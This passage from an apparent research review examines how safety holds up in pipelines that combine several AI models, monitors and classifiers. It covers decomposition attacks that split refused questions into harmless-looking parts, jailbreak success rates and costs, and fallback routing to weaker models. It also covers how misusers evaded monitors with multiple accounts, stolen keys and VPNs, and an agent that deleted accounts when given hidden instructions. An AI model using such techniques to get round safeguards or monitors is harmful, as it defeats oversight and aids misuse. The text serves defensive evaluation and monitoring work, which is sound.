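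This measure is useless on easy tasks. If the weak model already completes 90% of them, another model can add at most ten percentage points, however dangerous it is. Many existing benchmarks are too easy in this way. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used a simple prompt to get past models' refusals, and most of the models they tried then scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench.

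They therefore wanted questions that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. A strong model that did not refuse the questions also had to be able to answer them, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the question was bad. Several strong models agreed on an answer for 4,042 of the 4,800 candidates. Safety-trained models refused 1,227 of those, and only 50 biology questions passed the final filter for difficulty. The agreed answers may sometimes be wrong, because they were not checked against an expert answer key.

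GPT-5 got 1.3% of these multiple-choice questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a small Qwen model divided each question and combined the answers, the rate rose to 50.6%. The best of four jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of refusing, reached only 18.7%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak did about as well as dividing the question (67.3% against 65.6%). Dividing questions seems to matter most for the models that best resist jailbreaks.

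The uplift from GPT-5 is the difference between 50.6% and what the weak model would score alone, not the jump from 1.3%. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so if Qwen alone scored about that, the uplift was roughly 25 points. With fifty questions, the sampling error is also about 14 points either way, and picking the right option requires much less than carrying out a biological project.

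Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues checked whether the gain came simply from using more computation. When they divided similar questions that a strong model answers willingly, accuracy fell, so the extra calls weren't the cause. They also found a smaller gain on a separate set of cybersecurity questions.

GPT-5's safety training had some effect here, because the model answered only 48.3% of the parts, a far smaller share than the agents in Kothamasu's tests let through.

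In a more recent paper, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b direct an entire project. The agents it directed ran the stronger GPT-5.2 and did not have the full goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but between 36.7% and 40.0% of them when directing these agents.

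These experiments use a program in place of a person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial that is closer to how people really work. It gave novices access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared them on biosecurity tasks with novices who had only internet search. Because the first group had all the models at once, the comparison measures the models' combined uplift, not the contribution of any one company's model.

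Low uplift isn't always reassuring. If open models catch up with a company's model, that model's uplift falls because the alternative has become more dangerous. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that a provider's service may still help by running faster or connecting the model to better tools.

### A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of the problem. The proof treats abilities as items on a list and uses rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". For a set of abilities $A$, the closure $\text{cl}(A)$ contains everything that somebody with $A$ can reach by applying the rules until nothing new turns up. If $F$ is the set of forbidden results, $A$ is safe when

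$$\text{cl}(A)\cap F=\varnothing$$

The smallest example has two abilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and one forbidden result, $f$. Its only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. One agent has $u_1$ and the other has $u_2$:

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

Each agent passes a safety check on its own because it lacks the ability that the other has, but the two together fail it. In the pair of Opus and Llama 2 70B, $u_1$ would be the skill to write working code and $u_2$ the willingness to put a flaw in it.

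The rule has to require two things at once. If every rule had a single requirement, the pair could reach only what one agent or the other could reach alone, so two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians know the same effect, and security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. One counterexample proves that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't show how often safe components combine into an unsafe system.

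The model also leaves out a lot that matters in practice. It assumes a rule either always works or never does, whereas Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. The paper's abstract lists a version with probabilities among its results, but its section on future research treats this as an open problem. The model can represent a refusal only as a missing ability, although the same AI model may refuse one wording and accept another. It also can't represent a monitor that detects the user halfway through and closes the account.

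Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences contained a step with several joint requirements. These are ordinary dependencies, such as a travel agent needing both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. The figure shows that joint requirements are common in agents' work, but it does not measure harm. A provisional patent covers the methods, which is another reason to test them independently.

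The paper proposes pooling the abilities of all the agents in a group and checking for forbidden combinations. A company can try this with agents it runs, but no provider has a list of the other models its customers use. If a forbidden combination consists of two abilities and one comes with a model anybody can download, a provider can prevent the combination only by withholding the other ability, which may be as ordinary as writing good code.

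### Actors who used several companies' models

Threat reports from large developers show that people combine models, though the evidence is often indirect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group went ahead. In a third case, OpenAI realised that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic came from an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

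Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarised these cases as adversaries typically planning with ChatGPT and then using other models to carry out their schemes. That summary is more certain than the report itself, where the second step is mostly an inference. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) mentioned another example, a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

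*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 1,500 false headlines and as many image prompts. Claude couldn't generate images, so Anthropic says the prompts "probably" went to other companies' models. A French-speaking hacktivist had agents check findings from different AI models. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys to several providers' models from a single AI vendor and used stolen keys to continue its attacks.

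Sometimes an AI company combines models from different providers. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live customer conversations through Claude and used the answers as training data, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Some of those conversations contained sensitive information. If the allegation is right, the companies' customers were using a pipeline that included a competitor's model, presumably without knowing it.

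None of these reports measures what the second model added. Each company sees its own part of an operation clearly but has to infer the rest, so it uses words like "appeared" and "probably". OpenAI found no evidence in its 2025 cyber cases that its models had given anyone new offensive abilities. A year later, Anthropic described large gains in speed and scale, but mainly from Claude.

### Can a provider answer for other companies' models?

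A provider might argue that it can't be responsible for what people do with somebody else's model, and the argument has some merit. In OpenAI's 2025 cases, ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and the actors mostly asked for things like translations and changes to code. Many honest people ask for the same things, so refusing all such requests would deny them help while only inconveniencing a few criminals.

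Still, a provider can measure how much its model adds to what people can already do with other models. Jones and colleagues recommend continuing to do this after release, since each new model from another provider creates new combinations. A provider can also examine several requests together.

In the 2025 benchmark, Llama Guard 3 judged each request separately and was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing parts of refused questions from parts of permitted ones (AUROC 0.60). Training it on examples of such parts raised the AUROC to 0.76.

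Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory of up to 30 of each account's most suspicious requests, which it judged together. The small Llama Guard model improved only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger Llama model improved from 0.71 to 0.86. A memory of only the latest requests loses the early ones when a user sends many harmless messages in between. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better, although large amounts of harmless traffic still raised the false-positive rate.

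*Magnet* (2026) proposes that monitors track what a user has obtained over time, separately from any guess about the user's intent. Tracking either one by account fails when a user opens several accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore built a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its requests together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

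With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the projects and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to interrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9.01%. The test had about 27,200 harmless conversations, so each monitor interrupted roughly 400 of them at the first setting. At the second, the new monitor interrupted roughly 1,170 and the ordinary one 2,450.

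The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real traffic surely contains far less than one harmful conversation in a hundred. The harmless conversations came from coding and web agents. Security professionals' legitimate work looks much more like an attack, so the false-positive rate among them may well be higher. The delay is a smaller problem, since around 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. A cross-account monitor also has to compare one customer's conversations with other customers', which some won't welcome even if it rarely interrupts them.

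Memory across sessions has worked in real investigations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. The group had divided its work into small tasks that looked innocent. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, Anthropic uncovered the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic also linked the Bangladeshi operation's 29 accounts to one person.

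Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. One hacktivist campaign used stolen keys for a month. Blocking a stolen key stops the intruder but may also cut off the customer it was stolen from.

**Shared alerts.** These measures cover only one provider's customers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) finds that defences that track past requests depend on being able to link related ones, and two companies normally have no way to link theirs. Sharing information can partly solve this problem. OpenAI recognised its returning actor with the help of a report Anthropic had published, and both companies say they pass indicators from their investigations to industry partners.

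Such alerts have so far mostly followed an investigation, so they are better at stopping an actor's next operation than the current one. Faster sharing would catch more, but it would require companies to exchange data about people they only suspect. If one monitor then flagged an honest user by mistake, that user could lose access to several services instead of one.

**Access limits.** Providers can also restrict who gets an account. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation there that used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach them. Iranian state-aligned groups reached Claude using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Country blocks keep out residents who obey them, but it is unknown how many malicious users they deter.

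Identity or payment checks would make new accounts harder to open and account-level memory more useful, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest. But these checks would also take honest users' time, reduce their privacy, and exclude people without the right documents. A determined organisation can evidently obtain thousands of accounts, since Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 fraudulent ones to the Chinese company Alibaba.

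Limiting the strongest models may be a better trade-off, because fewer people need them. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to these models' extra safeguards against cyber misuse, but the actors may also have had less access to them or found weaker models good enough.

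*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety organisation FAR.AI, argues for a common minimum standard because, if one provider tightens its rules alone, people blocked by its safeguards may turn to another provider's model. A common standard would help against people looking for one model to do the whole job. It would help less against the combinations that Jones and colleagues tested, in which the capable model received no harmful request to refuse and the weaker one could run on the user's own computer.

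## What published safety tests and rules cover: a model, a product or a service

Developers can look up a safety score for most of the models in a pipeline. Nearly all of these scores are listed under a model's name, but some describe the weights alone and others describe a company's whole service, with its classifiers running. A score for the service is weak evidence of how safe the same weights are outside that service.

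### Different systems under one name

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 ranks closed and open models together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company accesses closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models locally "without safety classification systems". The aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a monitor. But a hospital that adds a good monitor to an open model has a safer system than the ranking suggests.

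The index adapts four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and adds a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless requests of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. For now, Artificial Analysis covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, such as child abuse and biological weapons. It leaves out data privacy, where the right answer depends on context, so a good score is no evidence about leaks like the one in Wu and Gong's secret project example.

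FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, explicitly scores the service with its safeguards in place. FAR.AI treats refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors as one set of safeguards, and estimates the cost of getting past all of them. Its testers ran several hundred thousand prompts, looking for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and at under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

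The cost of a jailbreak has an advantage over a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests, because it allows for an attacker who keeps trying. FAR.AI's figures assume an unskilled attacker, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. But the $14,000 figure doesn't show how much of Fable 5's protection comes from the model and how much from the classifiers around it.

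Those classifiers can also change while the model's name stays the same. About a week after FAR.AI published its results, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. It was meant to reduce false alarms, so the service may be just as hard to break as before, but FAR.AI's July result applies to the earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the update reached Anthropic's apps and platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. In the meantime, customers of different clouds could be using the same model behind different safeguards.

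Conversely, one set of weights can be sold under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model, with some safeguards relaxed in Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic notes which version it used for each test, but describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. It also reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers who call the model directly write their own system prompts and may not get that improvement.

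Tests differ in what they count as one attempt, too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Arena, a company that ranks chatbots by users' blind votes, has measured what repetition adds. It ran 735 dangerous requests five times each on 15 open models working as agents in an offline sandbox, as 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, and complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been

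$$1-(1-0.442)^5\approx 95\%$$

so this model must refuse some requests much more reliably than others. Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model refused in the end but had already taken an action. A tester who read only the final reply would have counted those as clean refusals.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested finished products. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators got information from each of them within 12 hours that the GAO judged viable for planning an attack. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's good results for Claude and GPT, because the GAO covered different harms and had people carry on a conversation, while FAR.AI searched for an attack that would work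 repeatedly.

### Refusals, blocks and failures

When a service turns down a harmful request, either the model refused or something around the model blocked it. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from those by the developer interface. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, similarly separates model-level from system-level refusals for two commercial models.

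The split matters to anyone who will use the model without the provider's classifiers, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the model would refuse on its own. Suppose a service turns down 95 of 100 harmful requests. The classifier blocks 60 of them, and the model refuses 35 of the other 40. Without the classifier, anywhere from 5 to 65 requests could get through, because nobody has seen how the model would respond to the 60 that were blocked. Karne's results suggest that it would refuse many of them, since monitors mostly catch what the model refuses anyway. To find out, a tester needs access to the model with the classifier switched off, and usually only the provider can arrange that.

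A harmful request can also fail because the model isn't good enough to fulfil it. In *UniSAFE*, Lee and colleagues wrote 6,802 test cases in which the same unsafe result can be reached through different kinds of input. In one task, the user builds up an unsafe picture through several edits that each look innocent. Three judge models rated every result as 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless output, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. If $a$ is the share of harmful outputs, $s$ their average rating and $R$ the average rating over all requests, then the share of refusals is

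$$r=1-a+as-R$$

Since $s$ must lie between 2 and 3, the published averages give a range for $r$. These are the results for the task with several edits:

| Model | Harmful outputs | Average rating | Refusals implied by the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.3% | 0.97 | 34% to 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 53.9% | 1.73 | 0% to 35% |
| Nexus-GEN | 19.4% | 1.31 | 0% to 8% |
| OmniGen2 | 17.4% | 1.29 | 0% to 6% |

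The open models Nexus-GEN and OmniGen2 produced fewer harmful pictures than GPT-5 but refused almost no requests. They probably couldn't follow the editing instructions well enough to produce what the user wanted. Lee and colleagues warn that risk scores don't distinguish refusal from inability, and they added a separate measure based on each model's judgement of its own output. A developer who picked OmniGen2 for its low rate of harmful pictures could lose that protection by upgrading to a more capable image model.

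A model's safety score for text is also a poor guide to the safety of the pictures it produces. GPT-5 gave harmful results for 6.2% of text requests and for 26.4% to 34.8% of requests in the four image tasks. OpenAI's image system cards are more useful for judging a product like ChatGPT's image generator, because they report what reaches the user after all the checks.

### When a flagged request goes to another model

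Claude's Fable models pass some flagged requests to a weaker model, chosen by subject. Opus 5 currently receives requests about biology, chemistry and the development of frontier language models, and the older Opus 4.8 receives those about offensive hacking techniques. The classifiers that flag requests check the user's message and the files and search results that the model reads. No model answers attempts to extract the Fable model's hidden reasoning.

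The switch is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but developers who use the API have to set it up. The same harmful request can therefore get an answer from Opus in an app and a refusal through the API. Evaluators can easily miss this difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

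Testing such a service takes at least three measurements. Let $f$ be the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, $h_1$ the share of the missed ones that the main model fulfils, and $h_2$ the share of the flagged ones that the fallback model fulfils. The harmful compliance rate of the whole service is then

$$H=(1-f)\,h_1+f\,h_2$$

If the classifier flags 90% of harmful requests, the main model fulfils 20% of those the classifier misses, and the fallback model fulfils 10% of those it flags, then $H$ is 2% + 9% = 11%. A tester who left the fallback off would report 2%. The other nine percentage points come from a less capable model, whose answers may do less harm, so it makes sense to report the two parts separately and to grade how useful the answers are.

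Ordinary benchmark scores don't measure $h_1$ or $h_2$. Like Karne's monitors, the classifier probably misses the softly worded requests that the main model tends to answer. The requests it flags are probably blunter, so the fallback model may refuse more of them than its average refusal rate suggests. The fallback model may also have its own classifiers, as Opus 5 does, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a further fallback from Opus 5.

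If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, which appears on screen as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the text already written. Without streaming, it starts again from the request, as Anthropic explains in its instructions for developers. A half-written answer may make a refusal less likely, since safety training often affects little beyond a reply's first words. Tests that send requests directly to Opus wouldn't show whether this happens.

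Agents make the routing harder to follow. A developer's fallback settings don't apply to model calls made from inside a tool, so each sub-agent needs its own settings. Without a fallback, a blocked request returns a response marked as successful, often an empty one. A scaffold that checks only for error messages may treat the empty response as a finished subtask and continue, much as Magentic-One continued when its planner had produced no plan.

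Testing also depends on the provider disclosing when it has switched models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards, hidden from users, against helping to develop frontier language models. After researchers complained, the company made them visible in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the interface now shows a reason when it flags a request. Before that, an outside tester could have scored the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's.

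### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act assigns different duties to the company that provides a model and the company that builds a system on it. According to its recitals, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 also requires an evaluation that includes "adversarial testing of the model".

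The Act calls a company that integrates somebody else's model a "downstream provider." If the company's system is high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants, the company must test it. The company and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs. These duties wouldn't normally apply to a shop's chatbot built from three companies' models. Its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they're dealing with an AI.

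The EU's code of practice, which model providers can sign to show that they comply, narrows this gap slightly. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, not the systems built on them. Under this chapter, though, providers should take account of "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Their safeguards should also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the examples given include both training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. A provider could therefore meet the standard with a filter that a customer's pipeline doesn't include. Providers can foresee that customers will put their models into scaffolds, but they can hardly test every combination with competitors' models.

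Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Safety can change a great deal below that threshold. Fine-tuning on harmless examples takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, and so would training Huzaifa's latent links, which greatly weakened refusals in two of the three systems tested.

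The code also covers outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reproduces a clause under which signatories "will not undermine the integrity of external model evaluations" by storing or analysing test runs without the evaluators' permission. For this reason, Anthropic gives its outside evaluators access with zero data retention. This protects the evaluators' test questions, but it may leave no earlier conversations for account-level monitors to review. The tests could therefore miss the contribution of the monitors that work best against divided requests. Some outside testing also happens before the product is finished. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of one Anthropic model.

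UK AISI's 2025 guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards comes closer to addressing how safeguards work together. A developer following it first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then describes the full set, including controls on who gets access and arrangements for keeping the safeguards effective. The developer then collects evidence, plans how to reassess it after release, and argues that the safeguards are sufficient. A high detection rate for one classifier wouldn't be enough, because the argument must cover the whole set. But the guidance is voluntary and written for developers of frontier systems, so the safeguards assessed normally all belong to one company.

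The customer who builds a pipeline from several companies' models is therefore mostly responsible for testing it. Only the customer has access to every step and to the final output, but they can't inspect the providers' classifiers or control when they change. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* is a ready-made test that grades an "AI system-under-test", which could in principle be a whole pipeline, but it uses only single artificial prompts and doesn't test longer interactions. The customer may also need each provider's permission, since sending hundreds of harmful test requests looks much like misuse and could get the account banned.

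When a user copies text from one company's chatbot to another's, there is not even a customer's test, because nobody has built a combined product that the Act could require anyone to test. A provider can still buy access to its competitors' models and measure what they add to its own, as Jones and colleagues recommend, but neither the Act nor the code specifically requires this.

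## What the cases share and how to test a whole pipeline

The table compares the main cases by who connects the models, what the aligned model or monitor receives, and whether it controls the final output. The results come from different requests and graders, so they can't be used to rank the cases.

| Case | Who combines the models | What the protective part receives | Controls the final output? | Did protection hold? |
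|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator, OpenAI | The provider | All inputs to the image tool and the finished picture | Yes | Mostly: 1.09% of adversarial prompts ended in an unsafe picture |
| Request monitors, Karne | A developer | The request, or the model's activations on it | No | Poorly: they caught 4% to 55% of the indirect requests that the model answered |
| Seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed | A developer | The request and, for the guard model, the answer | Yes | Against one search (2% harmful compliance), but the stack refused 83% of harmless prompts |
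| Chain with an unaligned Solver, Chen and colleagues | A developer | The request and the Solver's draft | Yes | No: harmful answers rose from 17.6% to 42.8% |
| Hierarchy with an unaligned Synthesiser, Chen and colleagues | A developer | The request | No | No: harmful answers rose from 19.5% to 52.8% |
| Map-reduce, Gringras | A developer | Workers get sub-questions, and the final call gets the question and their answers | Yes | Less well: safe answers fell by 7.3 points |
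| Divided tasks, Kothamasu and colleagues | A user | One harmless-looking part at a time | No | No: refusals fell from at least 88% to at most 17% |
| Two agents with a latent link, Huzaifa and colleagues | A developer | The request and altered internal signals | Yes | No: the harmful compliance score rose from 4.4 to 31.1 |
| Transferred safety direction, Poppi and colleagues | A developer | Nothing, because the source model doesn't run | No | Partly: unsafe pictures fell from 31% to 11% on one generator |
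| Opus with Llama 2 70B, Jones and colleagues | A user | The harmless part of the work | No | No: the pair succeeded 43% of the time |

Control of the final output was not enough to protect Chen's chain. The aligned Decider, whose job was to settle on an answer, saw the user's full request and wrote the last answer, but it still let many of the unaligned Solver's drafts through. OpenAI's monitor also had full information and came last, but its only job was to decide whether a picture broke the rules, and the software withheld the picture if it did.

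In the software teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, a safety lead with a written specification helped more reliably than extra reviewers, which gives this explanation some support. The evidence is still thin, because OpenAI's figure comes from the company's own test and none of these studies varied information, position and duties separately within one pipeline.

### Why protection failed, and where it carried over

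Safeguards failed on the divided tasks and in the combination of Opus with Llama 2 because the aligned model lacked context and received only harmless-looking work. A developer can reduce the problem by passing along the user's original request. In Ding and colleagues' tests, passing along the planner's full list of subtasks wasn't enough.

More context won't fix a weakness that safeguards share, such as the trouble Gemma and its monitors had recognizing indirect requests. A developer with this problem needs either a safeguard that works differently, such as the fixed rules that Yang combined with language models, or better training for the existing safeguards.

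Some pipelines have no safeguard after the last model that can do harm. A developer can fix this by adding a monitor there, unless that model runs on a user's own computer, in which case only the user can add one.

Altered inputs are easier to overlook because the model hasn't changed, so its published safety score still seems to apply. Huzaifa's trained links weakened refusals by altering the model's inputs, and a role prompt or a planner's rewording can have a similar effect through ordinary text.

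Protection carried over best when the information that revealed the harm reached a part of the system that could stop the request. GPT-4o planners stopped most of the openly harmful tasks, except in a scaffold that continued without a plan. Gringras's ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds, which kept the full question together, barely changed safety. Safety behaviour also moved between models when researchers designed a method to transfer it, as in Poppi's image generators and in proxy-tuning.

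### Where a safeguard should sit

Researchers disagree about how much of this protection can come from the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information to recognise misuse. A phishing email may look like any other message about a work deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. The model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

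They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but corrected this because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile. A model without context can therefore be right to refuse if the harm is serious enough and honest users lose little.

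Jones and colleagues provide good evidence for the argument, since even a perfectly aligned model could have helped with the harmless half of the work. Karne's results are weaker evidence. Gemma received every indirect request in full and gave answers that graders judged harmful, so a model better at recognising implied aims could have refused more of the requests.

The essay also rates some risks lower than developers now do. It says that open models add little cybersecurity risk, specifically in the automated search for vulnerabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have since classed leading closed models as high-risk for cyber and biological misuse, and estimates that open models are only 3 to 12 months behind.

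Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, apply a similar argument to agents. They accept that refusal works when the harm is in the text a model writes. A command to delete an account contains no harmful text, though, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the user allowed. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action should satisfy

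$$\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A$$

Counting refusals can't show whether an agent stayed within the access the user authorized. An agent asked to work on one folder may use a tool that opens the whole account, and a test that records only whether the agent refused or complied would pass it. Li and Zhao want a checker outside the model to compare every action with what the user authorized, then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. The checker should also establish whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read.

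There is evidence that training models to resist hidden instructions can backfire. One model trained this way deleted accounts in 78% of a set of attacks, while the original model refused. Models trained this way also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original.

These results are a good reason to distrust that training, but Li and Zhao conclude that no training can make actions safe, because the model never receives the user's permissions. A developer can often put those permissions in the prompt, and a model could learn to respect them. The outside checker needs them anyway. The unsolved problems Li and Zhao list include writing down permissions for open-ended tasks, passing them to sub-agents, and keeping false blocks to an acceptable level. Wu and Gong's tags, which also enforced rules outside the agents, blocked more than a quarter of legitimate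 workflows.

The condition also doesn't cover a malicious user who has all the necessary authority. The owner of a mailing list can authorise an agent to send a fraudulent offer to everyone on it. Every action the agent takes is authorised, so a refusal by the model might be the only thing that stops the email.

A model's refusals are also copied along with its weights, so a small company that downloads a model and never adds a monitor still gets them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running an open model can trivially disable an external filter and nobody can monitor all the copies. The Singapore Consensus makes protection inside open models a research priority for this reason.

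A model's safeguards protect less against somebody determined to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, for example by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already made thousands of open text models with safeguards disabled.

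Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which a model trained this way was more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological hazards through fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied later. A model's lack of dangerous knowledge would protect a pipeline even when a harmful question arrives in harmless-looking pieces, unless another model supplies that knowledge. But filtering doesn't make refusals more durable, according to Casper and colleagues, and one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

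For most products, it makes sense to keep the model's refusals and add outside checks wherever the necessary information is available. Li and Zhao see outside enforcement as a reason to remove defences trained into the model. Removing them would be risky in a pipeline with several routes, because a request on a route without the outside check would meet no safeguard.

### Drawing the routes and measuring the final output

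Suppose a company builds a homework app from several models. Typed questions go to an answering model, and a monitor reads each question and answer. For photographed questions, another model first turns the picture into a short summary, and the monitor receives only the final answer. If the answering model is busy, the app falls back on another company's model, which the developers connected in a hurry without the monitor.

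A tester first maps every route a request can take, including retries, fallbacks and calls made by tools. The developers' documents may not match what runs. Yang requested one version of a judge model and got a different one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had served each call, so it's worth saving that field whenever a provider supplies it.

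Next, the tester lists what each safeguard receives on each route.

| Route | The answering model receives | The monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | The question | The question and answer |
| Photographed question | A summary of the picture | The answer |
| Fallback | The question | Nothing |

Some gaps are already obvious before anyone runs a test. For agents, the list should also include each agent's permissions and which of those it can pass to sub-agents.

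The main measurement is the harmful compliance rate of the final output, on whole requests and separately for each route. Leave the fallback aside for now, and suppose that 80% of harmful requests take the typed route, where 0.5% end in a harmful answer, and 20% take the photograph route, where 6% do. The average is

$$0.8\times0.5\%+0.2\times6\%=1.6\%$$

However, anyone can attach a photograph, so a user who wants a harmful answer can choose the route that fails 6% of the time. The developer therefore needs both figures. Users can also benefit from a hidden router without knowing about it, because if they keep rewording a refused request, one version may go to a weaker model.

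The gap between routes can be far larger than in this example. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models it tested and none against the two strongest. A router that sends a few requests to one of those weak models could make the system much easier to jailbreak.

A clean result on a small test is also less reassuring than it looks. If a system produces no harmful answers in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

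$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1\%$$

If the tester splits those 300 trials between the routes in proportion to traffic, only 60 test the photograph route. Even if none of those 60 fails, the route's true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. It makes more sense to send the same number of requests through each route, then weight each route's failure rate by its share of traffic to calculate the average.

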